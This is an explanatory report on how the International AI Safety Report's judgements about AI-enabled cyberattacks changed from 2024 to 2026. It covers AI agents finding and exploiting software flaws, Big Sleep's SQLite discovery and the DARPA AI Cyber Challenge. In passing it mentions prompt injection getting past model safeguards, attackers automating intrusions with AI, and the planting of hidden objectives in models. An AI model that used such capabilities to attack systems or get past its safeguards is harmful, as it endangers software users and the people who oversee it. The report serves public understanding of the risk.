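# What the International AI Safety Report has concluded about AI and cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

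## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what it says?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of published research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It is written by independent experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and about 30 governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The interim report and both full editions have a section on cyberattacks. The interim report, published in May 2024, found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. The second full edition, published in February 2026, described criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in their operations.

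### Origin and editions

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the attending countries agreed to support a common scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK government at first called it the State of Science report. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. It took about six months to produce, and 75 experts contributed.

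The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors. The UK government (2025) published it on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, but the text was finished on 5 December 2024. Between those dates, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had clearly beaten earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. He pointed out that earlier gains in programming had already produced new evidence on cyberattacks.

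Bengio and his two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argued in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that a yearly report was too slow. Their remedy was the Key Update, a short report between full editions on important new evidence. The First Key Update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covers capabilities and their implications for risks, including cyber risks. It came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025). The Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management. It came out on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

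The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced it in a press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More than 100 experts contributed. They considered evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 the newest material behind its cyber judgements is at least a year old. The writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept cyberattacks but left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

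They chose the narrower scope partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel is a separate body, but the two are easy to confuse because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa. The UN panel released its own preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

### Who decides the wording

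The procedure dates from February 2024, when the UK government announced guiding principles that drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. These principles, set out in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final say on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including its wording. The writing group drafts the report with direction and support from senior advisers, whom the Chair also appoints. The Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees from governments and international bodies, meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. A secretariat collates those comments and coordinates the edits. Neither the panel nor any government has a veto.

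Those rules formally covered only the first two publications. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same process for 2026, with more layers of review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair take up their comments "where appropriate". According to the contributors' page, the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy.

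The figure of "over 100 experts" includes panel members and advisers as well as the writing team, which had somewhat more than 30 members. The contributors' page doesn't give credits for each section, so readers cannot tell from it who drafted the pages on cyberattacks. One of the writers, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, also co-authored HonestCyberEval, one of four tests whose results the 2026 edition uses to chart AI's progress in cyber tasks. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field.

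Alongside academics, the panel's members in 2024 included an official of the US Department of Commerce, the British government's chief scientific adviser and a nominee from Sony. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025 includes a US nominee, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the count for that edition as 29 nations plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The often-quoted figure of "over 30" includes both countries and organisations.

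The British government is more involved in the series than any other government. It commissioned the report, its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the Crown owns the text. Bengio has written that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and each full edition includes a statement that the writers had full discretion over the content.

Every publication in the series also opens with a disclaimer. Up to and including the First Key Update, it states that the report "does not represent the views" of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any supporting government. From the Second Key Update onwards, this is softened to "does not necessarily represent". In both versions, Bengio bears ultimate responsibility. It is therefore fair to attribute a judgement on hacking to the report or its writers, but not to China, the EU or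 any single adviser.

### Where to look for the panel's disagreement

Readers cannot learn which experts dissented on cyberattacks. The rules do not provide for votes. The Chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus, and the Chair decides any issues that remain open. A member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web notice last updated in July 2025, still mentions this option.

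The interim report has a page for such notes, titled "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, and neither concerns cyberattacks. He thought the report's general tone was excessively negative, and worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes, and called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission. The 2025 and 2026 editions list no such page in their contents.

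Later editions describe disagreement only in general terms and don't name who disagreed. In January 2025 the contributors wrote jointly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The conclusion of the 2026 edition says that they largely agree on the core findings but differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate, none of which is specific to hacking.

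Phrases such as "some researchers argue", which appear throughout the risk chapters, refer to disagreement in the published literature, not within the panel. The 2024 rules call for an account of disagreement "in the wider expert community". For example, a box in the 2026 edition covers tampering, which means secretly interfering with an AI system during its development. It cites some researchers who expect attackers to be able to plant hidden objectives that are hard to detect, and others who believe security measures will suffice. Readers can look up the cited papers but cannot tell from them whether, or how, the panel divided. The absence of stated disagreement within the panel is weak evidence that its members agreed, since the Chair may have reworded a passage to meet an objection, or a member may have dropped a minor one.

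### What kind of evidence the judgements rest on

The International AI Safety Report synthesises published work. Its writers run no experiments and recommend no policies. They accept sources that haven't been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to require it, but the 2024 and 2025 editions list signs of quality they look for, including a clear description of methods and an open account of limitations. Almost every striking number in the cyber section therefore comes from another source, where readers can check its conditions and caveats.

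Bengio explained at the start of the interim report's references that an asterisk marks a source published by an AI company, or a preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half its authors at an AI company. The First Key Update and the 2026 edition put the same mark beside reference numbers in the main text.

In the 2026 cyber section, all four references for the statement that state-linked groups use AI to improve their operations have asterisks, because that evidence comes from the developers' own security analyses. The only reference for a case in which an attacker reportedly automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion also has one. Only two of the seven references for AI's usefulness in discovering software flaws do. The evidence on real attackers therefore relies far more on companies than the evidence on technical skill does. This doesn't make it wrong, since a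 developer can see misuse on its own service that outsiders can't, but the developer also has a commercial interest in how that misuse is presented.

Companies now comment on drafts as reviewers, but the writers decide what to do with the comments. Bengio excluded private-sector input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers for the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition.

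The 2026 edition does not define a scale of confidence. Its account of scope and process, its introduction and its glossary do not tie words such as "likely" to probabilities or grade the strength of evidence. In a table of cyber threats, it describes AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or similar information) and deepfakes. For influence operations, it uses "likely". It gives reasons for both judgments but no numbers. Elsewhere it uses looser phrases such as "strong evidence" and "remains uncertain". A change in wording between editions may therefore reflect new evidence or only a different drafter.

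### The vocabulary of a cyberattack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to gain access or cause damage. For example, a hospital's appointments site might run on a web server, the program that answers requests from patients' browsers. If the server's programmer forgot one check, it may send private files to people who have no right to them. The flaw may exist for years without harming anyone. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability, such as code that retrieves those files. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and an AI system may be good at one and poor at the other.

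The maker fixes the flaw with a patch, a corrected version of the program that includes the missing check. The patch protects the hospital only once its staff install it. A flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet patched is called a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

Using an exploit is usually only one step in an attack. Security specialists call the full sequence, from surveying the target to stealing data or doing damage, an attack chain. In this example, the attacker would look for organisations that run the faulty server, choose the hospital, use the exploit to get in, secure lasting access and finally copy the patient records or lock them and demand a ransom. The attacker might also install malware, which is software designed to do harm, along the way. A person could carry out these steps while asking a chatbot questions. An AI agent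 would do more of the work itself, because it is a general-purpose AI system that can plan, act and use tools to pursue a goal with little human oversight.

Researchers cannot let AI attack real hospitals to measure such abilities, so they use artificial tests. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver must break into a prepared system, such as a copy of the server on an isolated machine, and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In other tests, the organisers plant flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in software. Because they know where the flaws are, they can score how many a contestant finds. A standardised set of tasks for comparing AI systems is called a benchmark.

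The skill that helps a thief find the flaw in the hospital's server would help the server's maker equally well, and the maker could then release a patch before anyone had written an exploit. The offence-defence balance is the question of whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more, and the International AI Safety Report has so far left that question open for AI.

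## What was the overall judgement on cyberattacks in each edition?

The International AI Safety Report reworded its overall judgement on cyberattacks with each new publication. The table sets out the judgements from the interim report, the first full edition, the First Key Update and the second edition.

| Publication | Overall judgement | Whole attacks without people | Attackers or defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
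| Interim report, May 2024 | "no substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks that could tip the balance towards attackers | Models appear unable to carry out multi-step tasks that need long planning | No substantial evidence yet of automation that could favour attackers |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Attackers "are beginning to use" AI, with "growing but currently limited risks" | No published system has broken into a real network on its own | "remains unclear" |
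| First Key Update, October 2025 | Performance in tests "is translating into real-world impacts", both harmful and beneficial | "significant weaknesses" without human guidance | "currently unclear" |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain" | No reports of a fully autonomous attack | "remains uncertain" |

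The overall judgements are hard to compare directly because each edition addressed a different question. The questions were whether AI could automate difficult work (May 2024), how large the risk was (January 2025), whether test results carried over to the real world (October 2025), and who uses AI and with what effect (February 2026). "Limited" and "uncertain" are therefore not on the same scale. The last two columns are easier to compare, and they changed much less.

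### From May 2024 to January 2025

The interim report judged that AI already lowered the cost and expertise needed for cyberattacks, and that it could help attackers deceive people on a larger scale. But it lacked evidence that AI could automate the difficult parts of an attack. Models had managed basic exercises and narrow tasks, such as breaking into a very insecure website, but had failed at longer tasks that required planning. The report added that better planning could make models capable of much more, including attacks that ran without direct human guidance.

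Eight months later, the next edition cited two kinds of new evidence. The first came from tests and research. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, entrants built systems that found, exploited and fixed flaws in real open-source software. Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which led to a fix. On OpenAI's own high-school-level hacking exercises, the best score rose from 20% to 43%.

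The other kind was about attackers. State-sponsored groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, study published vulnerabilities, help with programming and make malware harder to detect. The interim report's cyber section had discussed how AI could help attackers but had not described any such groups.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report still called the risk "currently limited" because AI remained weak at complex tasks and experts had to supply much of the specialist knowledge. It said this need for expertise had not changed since the interim report. It also noted that OpenAI rated its o1 model, then among the strongest, as low-risk for hacking. But it cautioned that rapid progress made it "difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term".

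The report's summaries differ slightly from the full text. The cyber entry in the executive summary describes capabilities as "significantly advancing" and the effect on the balance between attackers and defenders as unclear, without calling the risk limited. The list of key findings puts AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging", separate from "already well established" harms such as scams. The experts interpreted the evidence on these emerging risks very differently, with some thinking the risks were decades away and others expecting society-wide harm within a few years.

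### The Chair's note on o3

A footnote at the start of the cyber section in the January 2025 report refers readers to Bengio's note about o3, a model OpenAI announced after the text was final.

The note gave readers reason to doubt that the cyber judgement was still current, but no evidence for a different one. Its chart shows results on tests of advanced mathematics, competition mathematics, abstract puzzles and software engineering, none of which measures hacking. Bengio wrote that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. He added that the same abilities could help protect against misuse.

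Even so, this news had more bearing on the cyber judgement than on many others. The cyber section had already credited step-by-step reasoning with part of the recent progress on hacking exercises. It also cited a Google report that its Gemini 1.5 model, without such reasoning aids, had made no gains on the company's capture-the-flag tests. A much better reasoning model might therefore make "limited" out of date. Bengio took the o3 results as a sign that models could overcome earlier limits if they had more computing power to work on each problem, a technique called inference scaling. He also pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were bringing down the cost of the technique.

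"Currently" in "currently limited risks" refers to early December 2024, almost eight weeks before publication, and the newest model in the section's chart of hacking tests dates from September 2024. The writers could not assess o3 without reopening the text, so they left the judgement unchanged and added a warning. Their next judgement on cyberattacks came in October 2025, more than ten months after the text had closed, so in summer 2025 the latest available judgement still described 2024 models.

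### October 2025

The First Key Update drew on tests, reports of misuse and a forecast. The tests suggested that AI could find and patch software flaws and compete with top human teams in hacking competitions. In an opinion piece published the same day, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which leading models had a single attempt to write a working exploit for a known flaw in real software. The models' success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

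The reports of misuse came from AI companies, which described state-linked and criminal groups using their models, and from Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol reported a rise in language models intended for malicious use, which make it easier for criminals to get started. The forecast came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. The centre uses that phrase to mean a probability of 95–100%. The International AI Safety Report cited that probability but gave none of its own.

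"Translating into real-world impacts" is a stronger claim than this evidence supports, at least for harmful uses. The company reports showed that attackers were using AI, but not how much extra damage it had allowed them to do. The list of uses had barely changed since January: translating technical material, analysing published vulnerabilities, avoiding detection and writing code. The larger change was that criminal groups now appeared alongside states among the attackers using AI. The update's opening highlights do not mention cyberattacks, which suggests that this was not considered its most important finding.

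This edition kept two earlier conclusions. The first was that AI still had trouble completing a full attack without human guidance, so the main near-term threat was people working with AI. The second was that it was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. This edition also repeated the interim report's concern that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into the software they help write.

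### What the Second Key Update adds

The introduction to the Second Key Update, which covers safeguards, refers readers to the First Key Update for the risks of cyber offence. It says that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because of concerns about biological weapons, not hacking.

The report is relevant to cyber misuse because it covers how well safeguards work. One way to prevent misuse is to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill, but the report uses programming to show why this is difficult. Strong coding ability is valuable to legitimate users and also useful for cyberattacks, so a developer that removed it would make its own product worse.

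The alternative is to leave the skill in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers' figures showed that attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time. That figure is for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text designed to circumvent its safeguards, and does not measure how often someone asking for help with hacking would succeed.

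Safeguards on a company's own service also don't apply to models that people can download and run themselves. The International AI Safety Report estimated that these open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The cyber section of the 2026 edition warned that attackers could use them entirely offline, beyond anyone's oversight. Companies' misuse reports are also incomplete, because developers cannot see what attackers do with a model on their own computers.

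### February 2026

Bengio and colleagues updated their judgement because test and competition results suggested that AI's cyber capabilities had improved, especially in finding vulnerabilities, and because AI developers were increasingly reporting that attackers used their models. The newest of these reports, on the largely automated intrusion, appeared in November 2025, only weeks before the cut-off for evidence.

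The 2026 edition also expresses more confidence in the evidence as a whole. Its introduction lists cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks that "now have robust empirical evidence". The 2025 edition described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking as only "gradually emerging".

The "strong evidence" in the 2026 report, however, is only for the claim that attackers use AI. The report could not determine whether this had made cyberattacks larger or more severe overall, because recorded attacks could have risen for other reasons, including better detection. For example, reported thefts of data and passwords had increased, but the report judged that AI's contribution appeared limited and was probably secondary to other factors. On this point, the 2026 judgement is closer to "currently limited risks" than the phrase "strong evidence" suggests.

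The section is not entirely consistent about AI's effect on the scale of attacks. Its key points describe the overall effect as uncertain, but it later states that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and that only its exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. This may mean that AI enlarges some attacks while its overall effect remains unclear, but the section doesn't explain this. The more cautious statement in the key points fits better with the report's own warning that incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

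The warning about test scores also carried over from the January 2025 edition. A score can exaggerate a model's ability if the model saw the test material during training. It can also understate the danger if the testers failed to get the model to do everything it could, or if a person could easily have finished an attack that the model almost completed.

### Since February 2026

The second edition's judgement, from February 2026, seems to be the latest, as the team does not appear to have issued another Key Update or statement on cyberattacks since. The Australian government's page on the Second Key Update, last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes that update as the second of two since January 2025. The February 2026 judgement has no equivalent of the Chair's note to warn readers about newer models.

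The Decoder reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that AI's cyber capabilities have since grown faster than expected. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Capabilities would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

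This delay matters most for the 2026 judgement's statements about what AI "cannot yet" do, because they depend on the models available in late 2025 and a single new model could overturn them. The uncertainty about AI's effect on the scale and severity of attacks is likely to last longer, because resolving it would require better data on real incidents.

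## How good did the report judge AI to be at finding vulnerabilities?

The International AI Safety Report rated AI's skill at finding vulnerabilities more highly with each publication that assessed it. In May 2024 it mentioned the skill mainly as a way for defenders to save time. By February 2026 it described AI as "particularly good" at it. The evidence supports a real improvement in this skill, although several of the cited studies measured something narrower than the discovery of new flaws. Events since February 2026 have made parts of the latest wording out of date.

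### How the wording changed

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) treated finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together, as labour-intensive work that AI might partly automate, and did not judge discovery separately. Its most favourable statement about discovery was that AI could help defenders by significantly reducing the time people spend identifying and fixing vulnerabilities, though it said these benefits also had limits.

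Research from the same spring fits this caution. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues tested an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 real, publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had their published descriptions. When it had to find the vulnerabilities itself, it exploited only one of the 15 (7%).

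In a separate passage on finding vulnerabilities, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that AI could help attackers find flaws in source code (the text of a program as programmers write it) "to some extent", but that "traditional methods remain dominant for now". The same section reported "significant progress" in identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is compatible with the first statement, because it describes how fast AI was improving, not how good it had become. The chart that illustrates the progress is less clear, because its title is about finding vulnerabilities but some of the scores come from hacking exercises in which a contestant must also break in.

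The October 2025 update dropped the qualifier "to some extent" and the comparison with traditional methods. It stated that AI systems can discover and patch exploitable software flaws. The main figure accompanying that statement came from the DARPA competition, whose organisers had planted the flaws.

The 2026 edition went further, describing AI in its key points as "particularly good at discovering software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code". The main text makes a slightly weaker claim. It finds "particularly strong evidence" that AI gives "meaningful assistance" with discovery, which could still mean that a person directs the search and checks the results.

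No edition explicitly withdrew the January 2025 statement that traditional methods dominate. The 2026 edition mentions that the DARPA finalists' AI systems had access to conventional security tools, so some of its best evidence is for AI working with traditional methods rather than replacing them.

### Why source code is easier than a live system

All these judgements apply mainly to software whose source code the AI can read. In the hospital example, someone with the faulty web server's source code can read the whole program, including the place where a check is missing, and can test guesses on a private copy as often as they like. Someone attacking the hospital from outside sees only how its system responds, and may not know which programs it runs, how its staff have set them up or what lies behind the first machine.

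Bengio gave several reasons why the second task is harder for AI. The attacker has to explore the system, form hypotheses about how it works and change strategy when they prove wrong. The work also demands extreme precision, since one wrong character in an input can make the approach fail. The system gives little explicit feedback, so a model may not learn which of its many steps went wrong.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that training on very large datasets has made AI especially capable at finding flaws in publicly available code. They also warn that good results in tests on source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden.

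This protects live systems less than it might seem to, because many of them run open-source software, whose code anyone can read. An attacker can search that code for a flaw on their own computer and approach the live system only after finding one. AI may help with that search, though the attacker still has to reach the target and make the exploit work there.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

The best-documented discovery in the January 2025 edition came from Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google's vulnerability researchers built with Google DeepMind. In the autumn of 2024 the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable flaw in how SQLite handles memory. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this type in widely used software (Google Project Zero, 2024, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

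The researchers had the agent search SQLite using variant analysis, which starts from an earlier flaw or change and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. Attackers often succeed this way, because a programmer who fixes one mistake may leave a similar one in place. The researchers also thought that a definite starting point would suit a language model better than an open-ended search.

They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the altered lines and the programmers' note about them, and asked it to look for related problems in the current version.

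In the successful run, the agent read one such change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle a certain kind of database query. It read the related code and tried a test, which failed because its copy of SQLite lacked a component the test needed. It then looked for a substitute among the available components and wrote another test, which crashed the program. The crash came from a slightly different mistake than the one it had been looking for. The agent worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a summary that the researchers considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

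SQLite identifies each column in a table by a number, normally zero or higher, but it also uses −1 as a special marker. The flawed function treated this marker as an ordinary column number, so it could write data just outside the block of memory reserved for it and damage whatever was stored there. Attackers can sometimes use such damage to take control of a program. The researchers reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were affected.

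People contributed much to this result. They chose SQLite, partly because a team in the DARPA competition had already found a flaw in it. They selected the changes, wrote the instructions and gave the agent tools for reading and running code. They also supplied a version of SQLite with extra internal checks, one of which caught the bad number and stopped the program. In the ordinary version, the same mistake could have damaged memory without such a clear signal. But nobody directed the agent to the faulty function, and the change it started from was only loosely related to the flaw.

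The January 2025 edition describes this division of labour more informatively in its executive summary than in its cyber section. The executive summary says that AI systems discovered the flaw "with human assistance", whereas they had found and exploited other vulnerabilities on their own. The cyber section doesn't mention the assistance. Its key points say that AI "was also used to find and fix" the flaw, which is misleading because SQLite's developers fixed it. Its main text correctly says that Big Sleep "was used to discover" the flaw and that the discovery was used to fix it rather than exploit it.

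Google Project Zero also compared the agent with fuzzing, a traditional method in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. Fuzzing had been very effective on SQLite in the past, but neither SQLite's own tests nor a large public fuzzing service had caught this flaw. The researchers found that this was partly because one of the existing set-ups did not include the flawed component, and another contained an older version without the flaw. They then ran a suitable set-up, which still had not found the flaw after 150 hours of processor time.

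That comparison favours the agent, but it covers a single flaw, and the fuzzing tool was not well suited to database queries. The researchers called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective. They did not report how many of the agent's runs found nothing, so its success rate is unknown. The January 2025 judgement that traditional methods still dominated was consistent with the researchers' own view.

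The 2026 edition cites Big Sleep again, but for a different flaw, a critical memory error in a database engine that it does not name. Both of its references for this flaw are from 2025. A second find by the same system makes it less likely that the first was luck, but it still does not show how often the system succeeds.

### Teams of agents and unknown flaws

The January 2025 edition also cited a study in which several AI agents worked together. Bengio described it as evidence that such teams can find zero-day vulnerabilities, "albeit not highly complicated ones". Unlike Big Sleep, which started from the source code, these agents worked on websites while they were running.

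The results now available come from *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper that Bengio cited. An agent working alone tends to run out of room for its growing record of the task, and after trying one type of attack it struggles to go back and try another. The researchers therefore divided the work among several agents. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to look for. A manager then passed the job to one of six other agents, most of them specialised in a particular type of flaw or tool, and used the results of earlier attempts to guide later ones.

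The researchers tested the team on 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, rated from medium to critical in severity, and ran everything on isolated copies so that no real users were harmed. With GPT-4, the team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities when given five attempts at each, and its success rate per attempt was 18%. The researchers treated the five-attempt figure as more important because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

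Organising the agents as a team made a large difference. A single GPT-4 agent without a description of the flaw did about half as well over five attempts, and less than a quarter as well per attempt. Two widely used open-source security tools found none of the 14 flaws, and teams built on two open-weight models also failed every time. An agent given a description of the flaw did up to 1.8 times as well as the team, so finding the flaw remained a large part of the difficulty.

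A successful exploit cost about $24 in model fees on average. The researchers estimated that paying an expert to explore a website would cost about $75, though they did not mean either figure as the cost of a complete attack.

The study's design limits what it shows about discovery. The flaws were already in public databases, so they were zero-day vulnerabilities only from the agents' point of view. They had appeared after the period covered by GPT-4's training data, and the researchers made sure that the agents did not look them up. Rediscovering known flaws is a reasonable stand-in for finding new ones, but the agents' targets were certain to contain a flaw, which a real attacker cannot count on.

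The scores also measure exploitation, and Zhu and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure detection. A success implies that the agents found the flaw, since nobody had described it to them, but a failure could mean either that they missed it or that they found it and couldn't exploit it. In the two failures that the paper examines in detail, the agents missed the flaw because they never reached the vulnerable part of the website, which was hard to get to from the visible pages.

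The researchers also gave the agents background documents on each type of flaw and, where needed, a user account on the website. Without the documents, the success rate per attempt fell by about half. The sample was small and limited to websites. Bengio's qualification about complicated flaws was therefore justified, but the phrase "previously unknown" also needed qualifying.

### The evidence cited in 2026

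Bengio and colleagues support their statement about discovering vulnerabilities with seven references and two examples, the later Big Sleep find and the DARPA final. Both examples involve real software, though most of the credit in the DARPA final was for flaws that the organisers had introduced.

The seven references are more mixed. One is direct evidence of discovery, in which Microsoft's security researchers describe how AI helped them find flaws faster in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start up a computer. Another is a broad paper on how the most advanced AI affects cybersecurity. A third, from the security company XBOW, reports that the company's tools doubled GPT-5's performance at hacking.

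Three more references are about measuring hacking skill: one on capture-the-flag challenges, one on a wider range of offensive tasks, and one on asking outside participants to draw out an AI system's full ability. These tasks usually involve finding a weakness, but the organisers have made sure that one exists.

The last reference is CyberGym, a benchmark built from vulnerabilities in real software. The 2026 edition charts rising scores on it and cites it again as evidence that models have become better at finding vulnerabilities. But the edition describes CyberGym as a test of whether a model can produce an input that triggers a *known* vulnerability. This takes a good understanding of code, which also helps in finding new flaws, but a high score does not show that the model would have noticed the flaw if it had been unknown. The gap between those two abilities was very large for GPT-4 in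 2024.

This evidence justifies the claim that AI was useful for finding vulnerabilities by late 2025. It is weaker evidence of how AI compares with expert researchers or the best traditional tools, a comparison the edition does not make. "Particularly good" most likely means better than at other hacking tasks, such as breaking encryption or carrying out a long attack, where the edition judges AI to be much weaker.

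### Results since February 2026

Two months after the second edition appeared, Anthropic announced that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic was describing its own product, and "unprecedented" is not a measure of how many flaws the models find or how many of their reports are false alarms.

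Claude Mythos Preview also outpaced the trend estimated by the UK AI Security Institute, in which AI's cyber capabilities doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate covers cyber capabilities in general, so it does not show how many vulnerabilities AI can find, what share it detects, or whether its ability to find them improved as fast as its other cyber skills.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced models could surpass existing cybersecurity know-how within months. The Straits Times connected the attention to this risk with Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. The warning was a forecast about AI-enhanced hacking as a whole and did not measure how well models find vulnerabilities, but it came from agencies whose work includes defending government networks.

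In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described an unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents in October, which some security experts were calling "Black October". They attributed the risks and incidents to AI that was discovering vulnerabilities and helping hackers exploit them, while governments and companies rushed to fix severe flaws that AI had revealed. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, and the "hackpocalypse" in their title is a fear about the future. But the urgent repairs are more direct evidence than a benchmark score, because they concern real, previously unknown flaws in software that people were using.

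In the January 2025 edition, Bengio noted that much of the code already in use had never been examined with advanced AI tools and might contain undetected vulnerabilities. Once the tools became good enough, discoveries would probably surge even if programmers were making no more mistakes than before.

Some of the 2026 report's wording now understates AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. "Particularly good at discovering software vulnerabilities" is still accurate, but "meaningful assistance" is too weak for systems whose discoveries have prompted urgent repairs by governments and companies. The most outdated qualification is in the key points, where Bengio and colleagues state that AI's cyber capabilities have improved "at least in research settings". That was reasonable given what benchmarks could show in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI was finding serious flaws well outside research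 settings.

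## What does the report's figure of 77% measure?

The First Key Update and the 2026 edition both say that a single AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a DARPA competition. The figure is the combined result of seven teams' systems, and it is based on a total of 70 vulnerabilities, which DARPA later corrected to 63. With the corrected total, the teams together found 86%, and no single system reached 77%.

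### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Each team built an automated system that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help during the competition. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with organisers and teams. Many of these researchers had competed, including members of the winning Team Atlanta.

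The organisers wrote flaws into real programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They modelled most of these on past flaws but wrote them afresh, so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training. A few of the 63 flaws in the final were genuine ones that came to light while the organisers prepared the software. For 33 of the flaws, a system had to search a whole program. For the other 30, the organisers pointed out a recent change to the code that contained the flaw.

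To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and naming a suspicious line was not enough. Finding a flaw earned up to two points. A working patch earned up to six, because it saves developers more time. Late answers earned less, and a high rate of wrong answers reduced a team's score. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours.

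The semifinal in August 2024 used altered versions of five programs, including the web server Nginx. Nearly 40 systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found one real flaw in SQLite. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the August 2025 final, and its editor's note explains the corrected total.

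| All teams together | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, original total | Final, corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws to find | 59 or 60 (implied) | 70 | 63 |
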